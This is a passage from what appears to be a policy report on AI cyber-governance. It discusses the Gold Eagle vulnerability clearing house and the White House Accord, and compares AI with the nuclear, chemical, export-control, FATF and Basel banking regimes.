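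The uncertainty seems to have had a modest effect so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share. He also wants Congress to update the law's definitions for AI, for example to cover attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers.

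Legal protection doesn't guarantee sharing either. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the amount of threat data shared through the government's automated channel fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the law was fully in force.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, the US clearing house for software flaws that AI models find, launched on 14 July 2026 under the June executive order. The Treasury, the cyber agency CISA and the Department of War manage it. Companies submit flaws voluntarily to an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Software then removes duplicates and ranks the reports, and analysts pass the important ones to the makers of the affected software.

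The White House (2026) says Gold Eagle has already begun to receive and rank flaws, and calls the coordination "unprecedented". A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported doubts among outside experts. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist, thought a service that checks reports and removes duplicates would be valuable. But she said the Carnegie Mellon team lacked the funding to hire enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a single store of unpatched flaws is a "juicy target" for hackers.

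Another expert, Alex Stamos, saw no need for a government clearing house because private companies were already doing the job well. At least three industry projects do similar work. Stamos works for a company that sells AI code security, so he has a commercial interest in that view. The government can still help, because it knows which flaws foreign spies and criminals are likely to want and can tell maintainers what to fix first.

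Companies still have little assurance about what happens to the information they share. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Wiley advises companies that are unsure whether the 2015 act covers their work with Gold Eagle to look for protection in the terms of participation instead. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes a former government security chief who thinks industry participation could be one of the initiative's biggest challenges.

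Gold Eagle is also a national project for software that the whole world uses. Foreign users will benefit when a maker releases a patch, but the launch statement gives foreign governments no role in deciding which flaws come first. Gold Eagle can sort reports faster, but Anthropic's backlog suggests that the work of writing patches will still limit how quickly flaws are fixed.

### The White House Accord

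The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, deals more with the companies' internal practices. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

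Fixed dates are an improvement on the Paris Call, which has none, because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors are supposed to be in place a month before the standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and the law deals with it partly by making them liable for bad work, but a voluntary accord doesn't create that liability.

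An auditor who could read a company's logs might have noticed the Medicare breach or the false police tip sooner. Australia or Philadelphia might still not have heard sooner, depending on whom the auditor had to tell. None of the deadlines Reuters reported requires a company to warn a victim, a competitor or a foreign government.

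## What do the nuclear, chemical and export-control regimes teach?

Under the White House Accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. By contrast, most countries with nuclear material admit inspectors from an international agency, and chemical companies let international inspectors into private plants. States have cheated on both systems, but they are still the best evidence of how much outside checking governments and companies will accept. Several AI proposals borrow from them. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" on AI training.

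### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise to accept inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear energy peacefully, with help from countries that have the technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

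In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. Three of the nine, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT is only partly responsible for the low number, because American and Soviet alliances also protected many countries that might otherwise have built their own weapons. But the treaty gave each government some assurance that its neighbours weren't building them either.

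The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have not disarmed, and other members resent it. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022. The treaty survives these failures because its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The UN's panel on North Korean sanctions, by contrast, needed a new vote every year to continue.

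### How inspectors count plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its basic method is bookkeeping. A plant's operator records what enters and leaves, and regularly measures what is there. Inspectors check the records and take their own measurements. They then calculate the material unaccounted for:

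opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero, but no measurement is exact. If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, 80 kg could disappear within the margin of error. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material.

The agency uses the "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency also estimates how quickly a well-prepared country could turn each material into metal bomb parts. The detection goals in the last column come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary. They can be longer where the agency has concluded that a country has no hidden programme.

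| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
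| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

For the most dangerous materials, the one-month goal is longer than the time a country would need. The quantities are also disputed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. He estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it used 4 kg. That would be expensive for an agency chronically short of money, so the figures partly reflect what governments will pay for.

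Inspectors don't have to check everything. Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each with 1 kg of plutonium, and a cheat empties eight of them. An inspector who opens 25 at random has about a 91% chance of finding an empty one. The agency's 2001 standard for "high" detection probability was 90%. Its "low" standard was 20%, which an inspector could meet by opening three containers.

In 2024 the agency made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities, according to the IAEA (2025).

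### What bookkeeping missed

Counting declared material can't detect a programme that uses undeclared material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in buildings it had not declared, some at the same site. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the war.

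The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can also visit places with no declared nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that pick up microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. The EU treats the protocol, together with an ordinary safeguards agreement, as the current standard for verification. But each country decides separately whether to accept it. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had accepted it, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

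Even good detection doesn't guarantee a response. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Within months, their samples showed that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused further access and announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, which any member may do on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, and a deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for about eight years. North Korea left in January 2003, claiming that only one day of its notice period remained, and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors first found evidence of undeclared plutonium.

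Iran's case is unresolved. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the recent fighting, according to Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). That would be about ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. A year later, Iran had neither told the agency what happened to the uranium nor let inspectors return to the bombed sites, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). Iran said in February that the attacks had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). An interim US–Iran accord in June was supposed to restore access, but an Iranian minister said there were no plans to grant it.

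The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within a month. It missed that target by a wide margin in Iran because inspectors need the host government's permission, and bombing the plants gave Iran a reason to withhold it.

### Chemical plants and their trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans a whole class of weapons for everybody. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. It is a closer model for AI in one respect, because private companies own most of the sites its inspectors visit.

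Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different rules for each:

- Schedule 1 has nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection.
- Schedule 2 has chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. For most of them, a plant that handles more than one tonne a year must declare it, and inspections start at ten tonnes.
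- Schedule 3 has chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and now goes into plastics. Plants declare production above 30 tonnes, and inspections start at 200.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may ask only for what they need to confirm a declaration. Company staff go with them, and the company can cover sensitive equipment or negotiate which rooms they enter, as long as it answers their questions another way. Inspectors must also keep what they learn confidential. The American chemical industry helped design these rules and supported the treaty, partly because companies in countries that stayed out would have lost trade in the listed chemicals.

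Lists of controlled items go out of date. When Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not include Novichoks. In November 2019 members agreed to add them, and the change took effect in June 2020. But using the Novichok was already illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. The lists only determine what companies must declare. An AI agreement could likewise ban a harmful purpose in general terms and let experts update the technical thresholds.

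The convention's voting rules are also worth copying. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in that country, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. In most international bodies, the suspected country's allies could block the inspection just by withholding their approval. When members can't all agree, they can decide by a two-thirds vote. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to block the renewal of a UN–OPCW team that had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. The next year OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW the power to identify attackers.

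The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules didn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, perhaps because a failed search would embarrass the accuser and invite a demand in return.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germs and toxins as weapons but has no inspectors or other system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret bioweapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992.

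Governments tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) recounts that American drug companies lobbied against the plan because they feared losing trade secrets. The US government rejected the draft in 2001. The chemical industry had accepted inspectors a few years earlier, so companies don't always oppose inspections, but they need to believe that inspectors can do the job without learning important trade secrets. A chemical inspector can often check quantities and equipment without learning how to make the product cheaply, but a sample of a drug company's microbes might itself be the trade secret.

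Inventories are also of little use for controlling germs, because someone can grow a large amount from a tiny sample. An inspector who finds every vial in its place has therefore learned little. Model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model, pose a similar problem, and copying them takes almost none of the skill and equipment needed to grow germs.

### Countries that sell the technology

Inspections work better if suspect buyers can't get the equipment. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which goods need an export licence and on what terms to sell them. The Australia Group does the same for chemical and biological goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime for missiles.

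The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses, including electronics and some software. It has 42 members, not including China. Like the other groups, it is not legally binding. Members agree on a common list, and each decides under its own laws whether to license a sale.

Wassenaar's members must agree unanimously to change the list. Russia is a member, and since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 it has been able to block controls on technology its armed forces want. Other members have got around this by adopting matching national controls outside the group on items such as quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment. The EU added several of these items to its list in 2025. The American controls on AI chips also began outside Wassenaar in 2022, and allies joined later.

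The workaround is possible because the old list stays in force and members can do more than it requires. But companies now face lists that differ slightly between countries, and a country that legislates slowly may leave a gap for months. A like-minded group can act faster, but it loses whatever influence it had over the members it leaves out.

Wassenaar has already tried to control hacking tools. In 2013 its members added software for running and delivering "intrusion software" to the control list, mainly to stop sales of spyware to repressive governments. Security researchers protested that the wording could require them to get a licence before telling a foreign company about a flaw in its product. In 2017 members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. An export rule for AI models that find flaws would need a similar exemption from the start.

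### The resolution that covers everybody

Treaties and supplier groups mainly restrain governments. In the early 2000s, investigators found that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been selling enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, using parts from private workshops in several countries, some of which had no law against making them.

The UN Security Council filled this gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds all UN members without their having to sign or ratify it. They must outlaw attempts by non-state actors, such as terrorists and smugglers, to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also track and guard dangerous materials and control their borders and exports. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, since all the permanent members feared terrorists and none had to give up anything of its own.

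About 185 of the 193 UN members have filed at least one report on what they have done, which is impressive given that many poor countries never asked for this duty. But the reports describe laws, and the committee that reviews them does not carry out inspections or impose penalties. The resolution asks for "appropriate effective" measures without defining them. Progress has been uneven, and many countries still have weak export controls or none that they enforce. FATF, which assesses results as well as laws, has found similarly weak enforcement of UN proliferation sanctions.

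The resolution fits AI-enabled crime better than the NPT does, because it deals with people no government controls. A similar duty to outlaw and investigate the misuse of AI wouldn't depend on counting anything. But it would have the same weakness, because passing a law is much easier than training the police and customs officers to enforce it.

### Testing the comparison with AI

Six features helped the nuclear regime work. Advanced AI chips share more of them than model weights do.

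| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A countable material | Yes, and radiation helps to detect it | Mostly, but chips emit no radiation | No, because a copy leaves the original in place |
| Few suppliers | 6–59 makers of each controlled civilian good | 1–3 companies at many stages of production | A few developers, until one publishes the weights |
| Visible facilities | Usually, though Iraq hid some | Yes, for the largest data centres | No |
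| Agreed danger | Widely, since 1945 | Disputed | Disputed |
| Civilian benefits to offer | Nuclear power and medicine | Access to chips | Access to closed models |
| Time to respond | Days to a year | Months to gather chips and train a model | Hours once someone has a copy |

The supplier figures come from Belfield, who makes one of the most detailed cases for controlling chips the way governments control uranium. If only a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries can make an essential part, a small group of governments can control who gets it. He would let only countries that meet common AI safety rules import advanced chips.

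Counting chips would be fairly easy. If 1% of the chips in a data centre were missing, an inspector who checked about 230 serial numbers at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the building was supposed to hold 50,000 chips or 500,000. Deciding how many chips matter would be much harder, because that number could fall as developers' methods improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium remains equally dangerous. Belfield describes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a common threshold for the training runs that deserve scrutiny. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so about 32,000 of them could reach the threshold in 90 days. But if developers' methods became three times as efficient each year, about 3,600 could train an equivalent model in the same time two years later.

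Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys 20 ways of checking or controlling chips and finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters built into chips, exist only as designs. Cloud companies' billing records are available today, but they help mainly with regulation inside one country. He cites an estimate that such chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started now, that point would come between 2032 and 2034. He thinks chip production could stop being so concentrated by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one. These are Ansari's own judgements of published research, so the dates are rough, but they leave little room for delay.

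The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and give off heat that satellites can detect. Finding out what their chips are doing is more difficult. In tests that Ansari cites, software correctly identified AI training 95% of the time, but nobody was trying to fool it. A developer could also spread the work over several cloud companies so that each part fell below the reporting threshold. Ansari thinks chip controls should be designed so that cheating leaves evidence, since a determined state could probably defeat any physical protection on a few chips but not easily on thousands.

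None of this helps once a model's weights exist. Copying a model leaves the original file in place, so nothing goes missing as it would if someone stole plutonium. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to copy on a one-gigabit connection. Ansari notes that such a large transfer may be easier to spot than the theft of a small file, so good security at the developer can still help. But security can't help if the developer publishes the weights. An attacker then needs only a few machines or a rented account, and no inspector would have a reason to visit.

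Nuclear weapons are also a poor political comparison for AI. After Hiroshima, no government doubted what an atomic bomb could do, but governments have no such shared view of what AI can do. Limits on AI hacking would also take away something intelligence agencies use regularly, whereas nuclear weapons are not in regular use.

Civilian benefits are a stronger basis for a bargain. Many countries want chips and access to the best models, just as they once wanted reactors. But they would have to trust the offer, and after the American order of June 2026 they would want protection against being cut off. The offer is also worth less to a country that can download a Chinese model for free or, like China, make its own chips.

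### The best arguments on each side

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that the standard objections to the analogy are that AI is general-purpose software, that private companies develop it quickly, and that nobody has agreed on its risks or on how to verify a limit. Together, these make a strong case against the comparison. Nuclear controls work by keeping a scarce material away from people who want it, but very capable models are scarce for only a few months before anyone can have one. The nuclear regime also took about 40 years to get from the founding of the IAEA to the Additional Protocol, and that reform came only after Iraq's deception. At that pace, an AI agency founded today would not make a comparable reform until the 2060s.

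History also suggests that rivals reject controls that preserve another country's lead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would own all dangerous nuclear technology. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. The NPT became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. China does not yet have a comparable reason to accept American control of AI chips.

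Supporters of the comparison can concede most of this and reply that the nuclear regime never had to work perfectly. It failed in Iraq and North Korea but still left the world with far fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared, because it made weapons slower, riskier and more expensive to get. AI controls could do the same for the most dangerous future models. The supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment ever was. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that if governments prepare now and focus on hardware, verifying an AI treaty need not be harder than verifying past nuclear agreements. The NPT also shows that bitter rivals can cooperate to keep a weapon away from third parties.

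Hatz thinks comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even if the two aren't alike. She finds that researchers also use the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what won't work, and to make ambitious ideas respectable. This is true, but almost any piece of history could be useful in these ways. Her method also favours finding the comparison useful, because she left out works that made no recommendations for AI and works that criticised the comparison without studying a nuclear case closely.

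The arguments are partly about different problems. The IAEA is a good precedent for finding out who is training the next frontier model, because training still needs many chips in a few places, but not for stopping a gang from using last year's model against a hospital. A government would get more help with the second problem from the chemical convention's ban on harmful purposes and from Resolution 1540, which requires every state to act against criminals on its own territory. Neither requires inspectors to find a copied file, but both depend on police and courts in countries that may have little interest in pursuing the case.

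## What do the anti-money-laundering and banking-standards regimes teach?

Financial regulators have spent decades getting reluctant governments to act against crime, mostly without treaties. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can't fine anyone or demand entry to a building, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards against money laundering. The Basel Committee, which writes safety rules for banks, has no legal authority either, but more than 100 countries adopted its first major rule. Both depend on banks, which governments license and can punish.

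### How FATF grades a country

The G7 countries created FATF at their 1989 summit in Paris, as a special issue of the RUSI Journal recounts. They and a few partners gave it one year to study how drug traffickers laundered their profits. In 1990 it published 40 Recommendations, which are soft law and which it has revised several times since. Under them, governments should, for example, make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and freeze the assets of people under UN sanctions. FATF extended them to cover terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001 and proliferation financing in 2012.

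FATF has 38 member countries and territories, and regional bodies modelled on it bring the total to 205. Members judge one another through mutual evaluations, which have four steps:

1. Experts from other countries compare the country's laws with each Recommendation.
2. They visit and question officials, police and banks about what happens in practice.
3. They send the country a draft report, which it can dispute.
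4. All the members discuss the report, settle the ratings and publish it.

The experts rate laws and results separately. They rate a country's laws as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each of the 40 Recommendations, and its results as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 practical goals. A country can therefore be rated compliant for a law that tells banks to freeze North Korean assets, but low for results if its banks never check for such assets.

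The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) used to evaluate countries' anti-money-laundering controls about once a decade. It began a stricter round with Belgium and Malaysia, and its reports on them put more weight on results (FATF, 2025). Each country now also gets a list of the most important improvements and three years to make them (FATF, 2026).

Bad ratings can put a country on one of FATF's public lists.

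| List | What FATF asks other countries to do | Who was on it at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Take the country's weaknesses into account | Several countries, including Vietnam and Iraq |
| Black list, extra checks | Look harder at customers and payments | Myanmar |
| Black list, countermeasures | Restrict or end business with the country | Iran and North Korea |

A country on FATF's grey list has promised to carry out an action plan by set dates, and FATF visits to check before removing the country. FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco on 30 October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) report in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that FATF also put Vietnam on notice for slow reform.

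### How a listing becomes a cost

FATF doesn't tell banks to avoid countries on the grey list, but national authorities pass the lists on to banks, which have their own reasons to react. In October, the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American institutions to consider FATF's position on the listed countries when they review their policies.

Suppose a bank in New York earns $200,000 a year by handling dollar payments for a small foreign bank. Its checks cost $50,000. Each year it also has a 0.05% chance of missing a launderer and paying a $100 million fine, which adds an expected cost of $50,000. That leaves an expected profit of $100,000. Then FATF puts the foreign bank's country on the grey list. The New York bank now spends $150,000 on checks, and its lawyers think the risk of a fine has doubled, because prosecutors could say the bank had been warned. The bank now expects to lose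 $50,000 a year on the account, so it closes it.

The closure makes it harder for the foreign country's businesses to pay suppliers and borrow abroad, which gives them a reason to press their government for reform. They have this reason even though no government ordered the closure and their country broke no treaty.

### Does listing work?

Whether this happens on a large scale is disputed. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that international banks moved money away from listed countries. In her data from 2010 to 2015, cross-border bank liabilities were about 14% lower when a country was on a list. She also found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. Her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, which a Lawfare reviewer considered rigorous, describes business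 groups and officials in Thailand and the Philippines who pushed for reform because they feared a listing.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubt the financial part of this account. In later work they reran Morse's test and found that gaps in the economic data had cut the sample from 47 listed countries to ten. When they left out the variables with gaps, they could use all 47, along with 88 countries that FATF had never listed. The estimated fall shrank to about 2% and could easily have been chance. Leaving out the same variables for the original ten countries hardly changed Morse's result, so the difference came mainly from which countries were included. They also found no significant fall in foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, or World Bank aid.

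One view is that anti-money-laundering lists add little to what banks already know. A bank has to watch dozens or even hundreds of official lists, and it can buy a detailed report on an individual customer from a specialist company. On this view, governments pass laws because they believe a listing would hurt them, whether or not it would.

Two other studies did find financial harm. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) used machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for. It estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The Inter-American Development Bank study *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* estimated a fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. If that continued for a year, the loss would be between a sixth and a third of the IMF paper's estimate.

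The development bank's study also compared inflows just before and just after FATF announced its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. This comparison is useful because a country's economy rarely changes much in the same few days for unrelated reasons. It may understate the full effect, since investors who expect a listing can leave during the evaluation. The smaller estimates therefore seem more believable than zero or 7.6%, though the disagreement over Morse's sample shows how much the results depend on which countries have good data. The evidence that governments change their laws to avoid a listing is stronger than the evidence on how much a listing costs.

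### Laws that change little

Governments can respond to a threatened listing by passing a law and then doing little to enforce it. Azinge-Egbiri found this pattern in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, and FATF's ratings on proliferation financing suggest that the pattern is common. By April 2025, just over half of the 194 countries assessed were at least largely compliant in law with FATF's Recommendation on UN proliferation sanctions, and 13% were fully compliant. Only 16% were enforcing those sanctions effectively.

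The average combines very different results for richer and poorer countries. FATF rated 45% of its own members effective, compared with 10% of the countries that belong only to its regional bodies. Shortages of money and staff probably explain many of the low ratings, but they can't explain all of them, because more than half of FATF's own members also fell short, nearly two decades after the UN first imposed sanctions on North Korea.

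Banks don't always apply the rules either. Findley, Nielson and Sharman contacted banks around the world as fictitious customers whose details should have raised suspicion. Many banks offered them services anyway, and banks in the leading financial powers were among the worst.

Other banks are too cautious and drop whole groups of customers, which regulators call de-risking. The New York bank in the example saves money by closing the account, but the foreign bank's honest customers lose access to dollars along with any launderers. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts, including Dahabshiil, through which many Somalis abroad sent money to support their families. FATF has tried to limit some of this harm. In June 2026 it changed its standard on terrorist sanctions so that the sanctions don't block humanitarian aid.

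An AI developer could react the same way. If it faced large fines for serving attackers but no penalty for refusing legitimate security researchers, it would probably refuse too many people, especially in countries where it has few customers.

### Powerful countries get gentler treatment

Some important countries have spent time on FATF's grey list, including South Africa and Türkiye, both G20 members. The United States has never been on it, even though evaluators in 2016 gave American rules on identifying companies' real owners the lowest grade. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

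FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension still stood in June 2026. Russia can't take part in FATF's meetings, but it still has to follow the standards and remains in a regional body. FATF has not put Russia on either list. Ukrinform's *Russia not added to FATF 'blacklist' again; membership remains suspended* reports that in October 2024 FATF decided against listing Russia and instead told countries to watch for attempts to get around measures against it.

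FATF suspended Russia's membership but did not list the country, which might have cost it money. The technical argument against listing is that FATF grades a country's defences against illicit finance, and a government can have good defences while it finances a war. But FATF also decides by consensus, so a few members that trade with Russia could prevent a listing.

Many poorer countries also think the system treats them unfairly. Work in the RUSI Journal examines who sets the rules and whether countries fairly share the cost of following them. An AI regime that graded poor countries and spared the home countries of the leading developers would face the same complaint, and the complaint would be more justified because most of the risky models come from the countries being spared.

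### How long it took to cover cryptocurrency

Bitcoin began in January 2009, and criminals used it almost from the start. FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency firms in October 2018 and adopted the detailed rules in June 2019, about ten years after Bitcoin began.

Countries have been slow to apply these standards. FATF (2026) reports the legal ratings of 149 jurisdictions as of April: one was fully compliant, 51 were largely compliant, 64 were partially compliant and 33 were not compliant. About 35% were at least largely compliant, up from about a quarter in 2022. If that share kept rising at its 2022–2026 pace, it would reach 100% in about 2050. At the last year's pace, it would do so in the late 2030s. These projections are very rough because FATF assessed different countries in different years, and the ratings cover only laws.

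The "travel rule" has spread faster. It requires a cryptocurrency firm to send the names of the payer and the recipient along with the money, as banks do. FATF (2026) found that 83% of the 129 jurisdictions that answered its questions on the rule had passed such a law, up from 73% in 2025. That is only about 107 of the network's 205 jurisdictions, or roughly half. FATF did not ask some of the 76 that gave no answer, because they ban cryptocurrency firms. Almost half of the jurisdictions with a law had never taken supervisory action under it.

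Banning cryptocurrency firms hasn't solved the problem. In 2026, 23% of the countries surveyed had full or partial bans, up from 11% in 2023. FATF rated only six of these 33 countries largely compliant and none fully compliant, partly because a government that bans a business still has to find the people who run it illegally. Companies can also serve a country's residents from abroad.

FATF has had the most trouble with decentralised finance, in which software on a blockchain exchanges or lends money without a company in the middle. FATF's standards apply if somebody controls the software in practice, but authorities often can't identify that person. Of 142 jurisdictions that answered, 44 said their rules covered such arrangements. Four required a licence and two had issued one. If nobody is in control, the standards don't apply, and FATF can only recommend other ways to reduce the risk.

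The rules also had advantages that AI rules would lack. FATF already had members, evaluators and lists, and cryptocurrency firms' business is similar to banking. The jurisdictions that FATF considers most important for the industry have about 97% of the world market, so an average across all jurisdictions understates the importance of progress there. It still took seven years for about a third of the assessed jurisdictions to pass adequate laws.

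### Why competing regulators agreed on bank capital

On the late afternoon of 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency bets. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in German marks that day, but it was still morning in New York, and the dollars they were owed in return never arrived. By the end of the year, the central bank governors of the leading industrial countries had set up the Basel Committee, in which supervisors from a dozen countries could work out who should oversee banks that operate across borders.

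Fourteen years later, the Committee issued its best-known rule, the 1988 Basel Accord. It required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, after weighting the assets by risk. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Ordinary business loans counted in full, so $100 million of them required $8 million of capital. The same amount of home mortgages counted at half its value and required $4 million. Government bonds from rich countries required none.

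Regulators wanted safer banks but worried that their banks would lose business to foreign competitors. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 15% a year and depositors accept 5%. A bank that has to finance $8 of every $100 loan with shareholders' capital, instead of $4, pays an extra 40 cents a year. It may lose the customer to a foreign bank whose regulator requires less capital. Every country might have been better off if all had raised their requirements together, but each had a reason not to go first.

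A debt crisis and a threat to foreign banks changed this. In 1982 Mexico announced it could not repay its debts, and other Latin American countries followed, which endangered the largest American banks. The next year Congress approved more money for the IMF but told American regulators to strengthen bank capital and seek similar rules abroad. American banks complained that Japanese competitors were operating with less capital. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard. Foreign banks that wanted to grow in New York or London had reason to fear they would have to meet it too.

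Japan joined within the year, in return for a concession. Its banks held large amounts of shares that had risen in value, and the accord let banks count 45% of such unrealised gains as capital. The concession weakened the standard, as became clear when Japanese share prices collapsed in 1990.

Political scientists disagree about whether the accord was mainly a joint effort to make banking safer or an American effort to impose costs on Japanese competitors. The two explanations are compatible. Congress acted because of the debt crisis, and Japan agreed because the American and British markets were so large.

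Countries outside the Committee copied the rule because their banks also wanted to do business abroad and a familiar ratio reassured lenders. Anybody could compare the ratio across banks, which helped the rule spread, but the measure was crude. A loan to a weak company required as much capital as a loan to a strong one, so banks could earn more by taking risks that the ratio didn't reflect.

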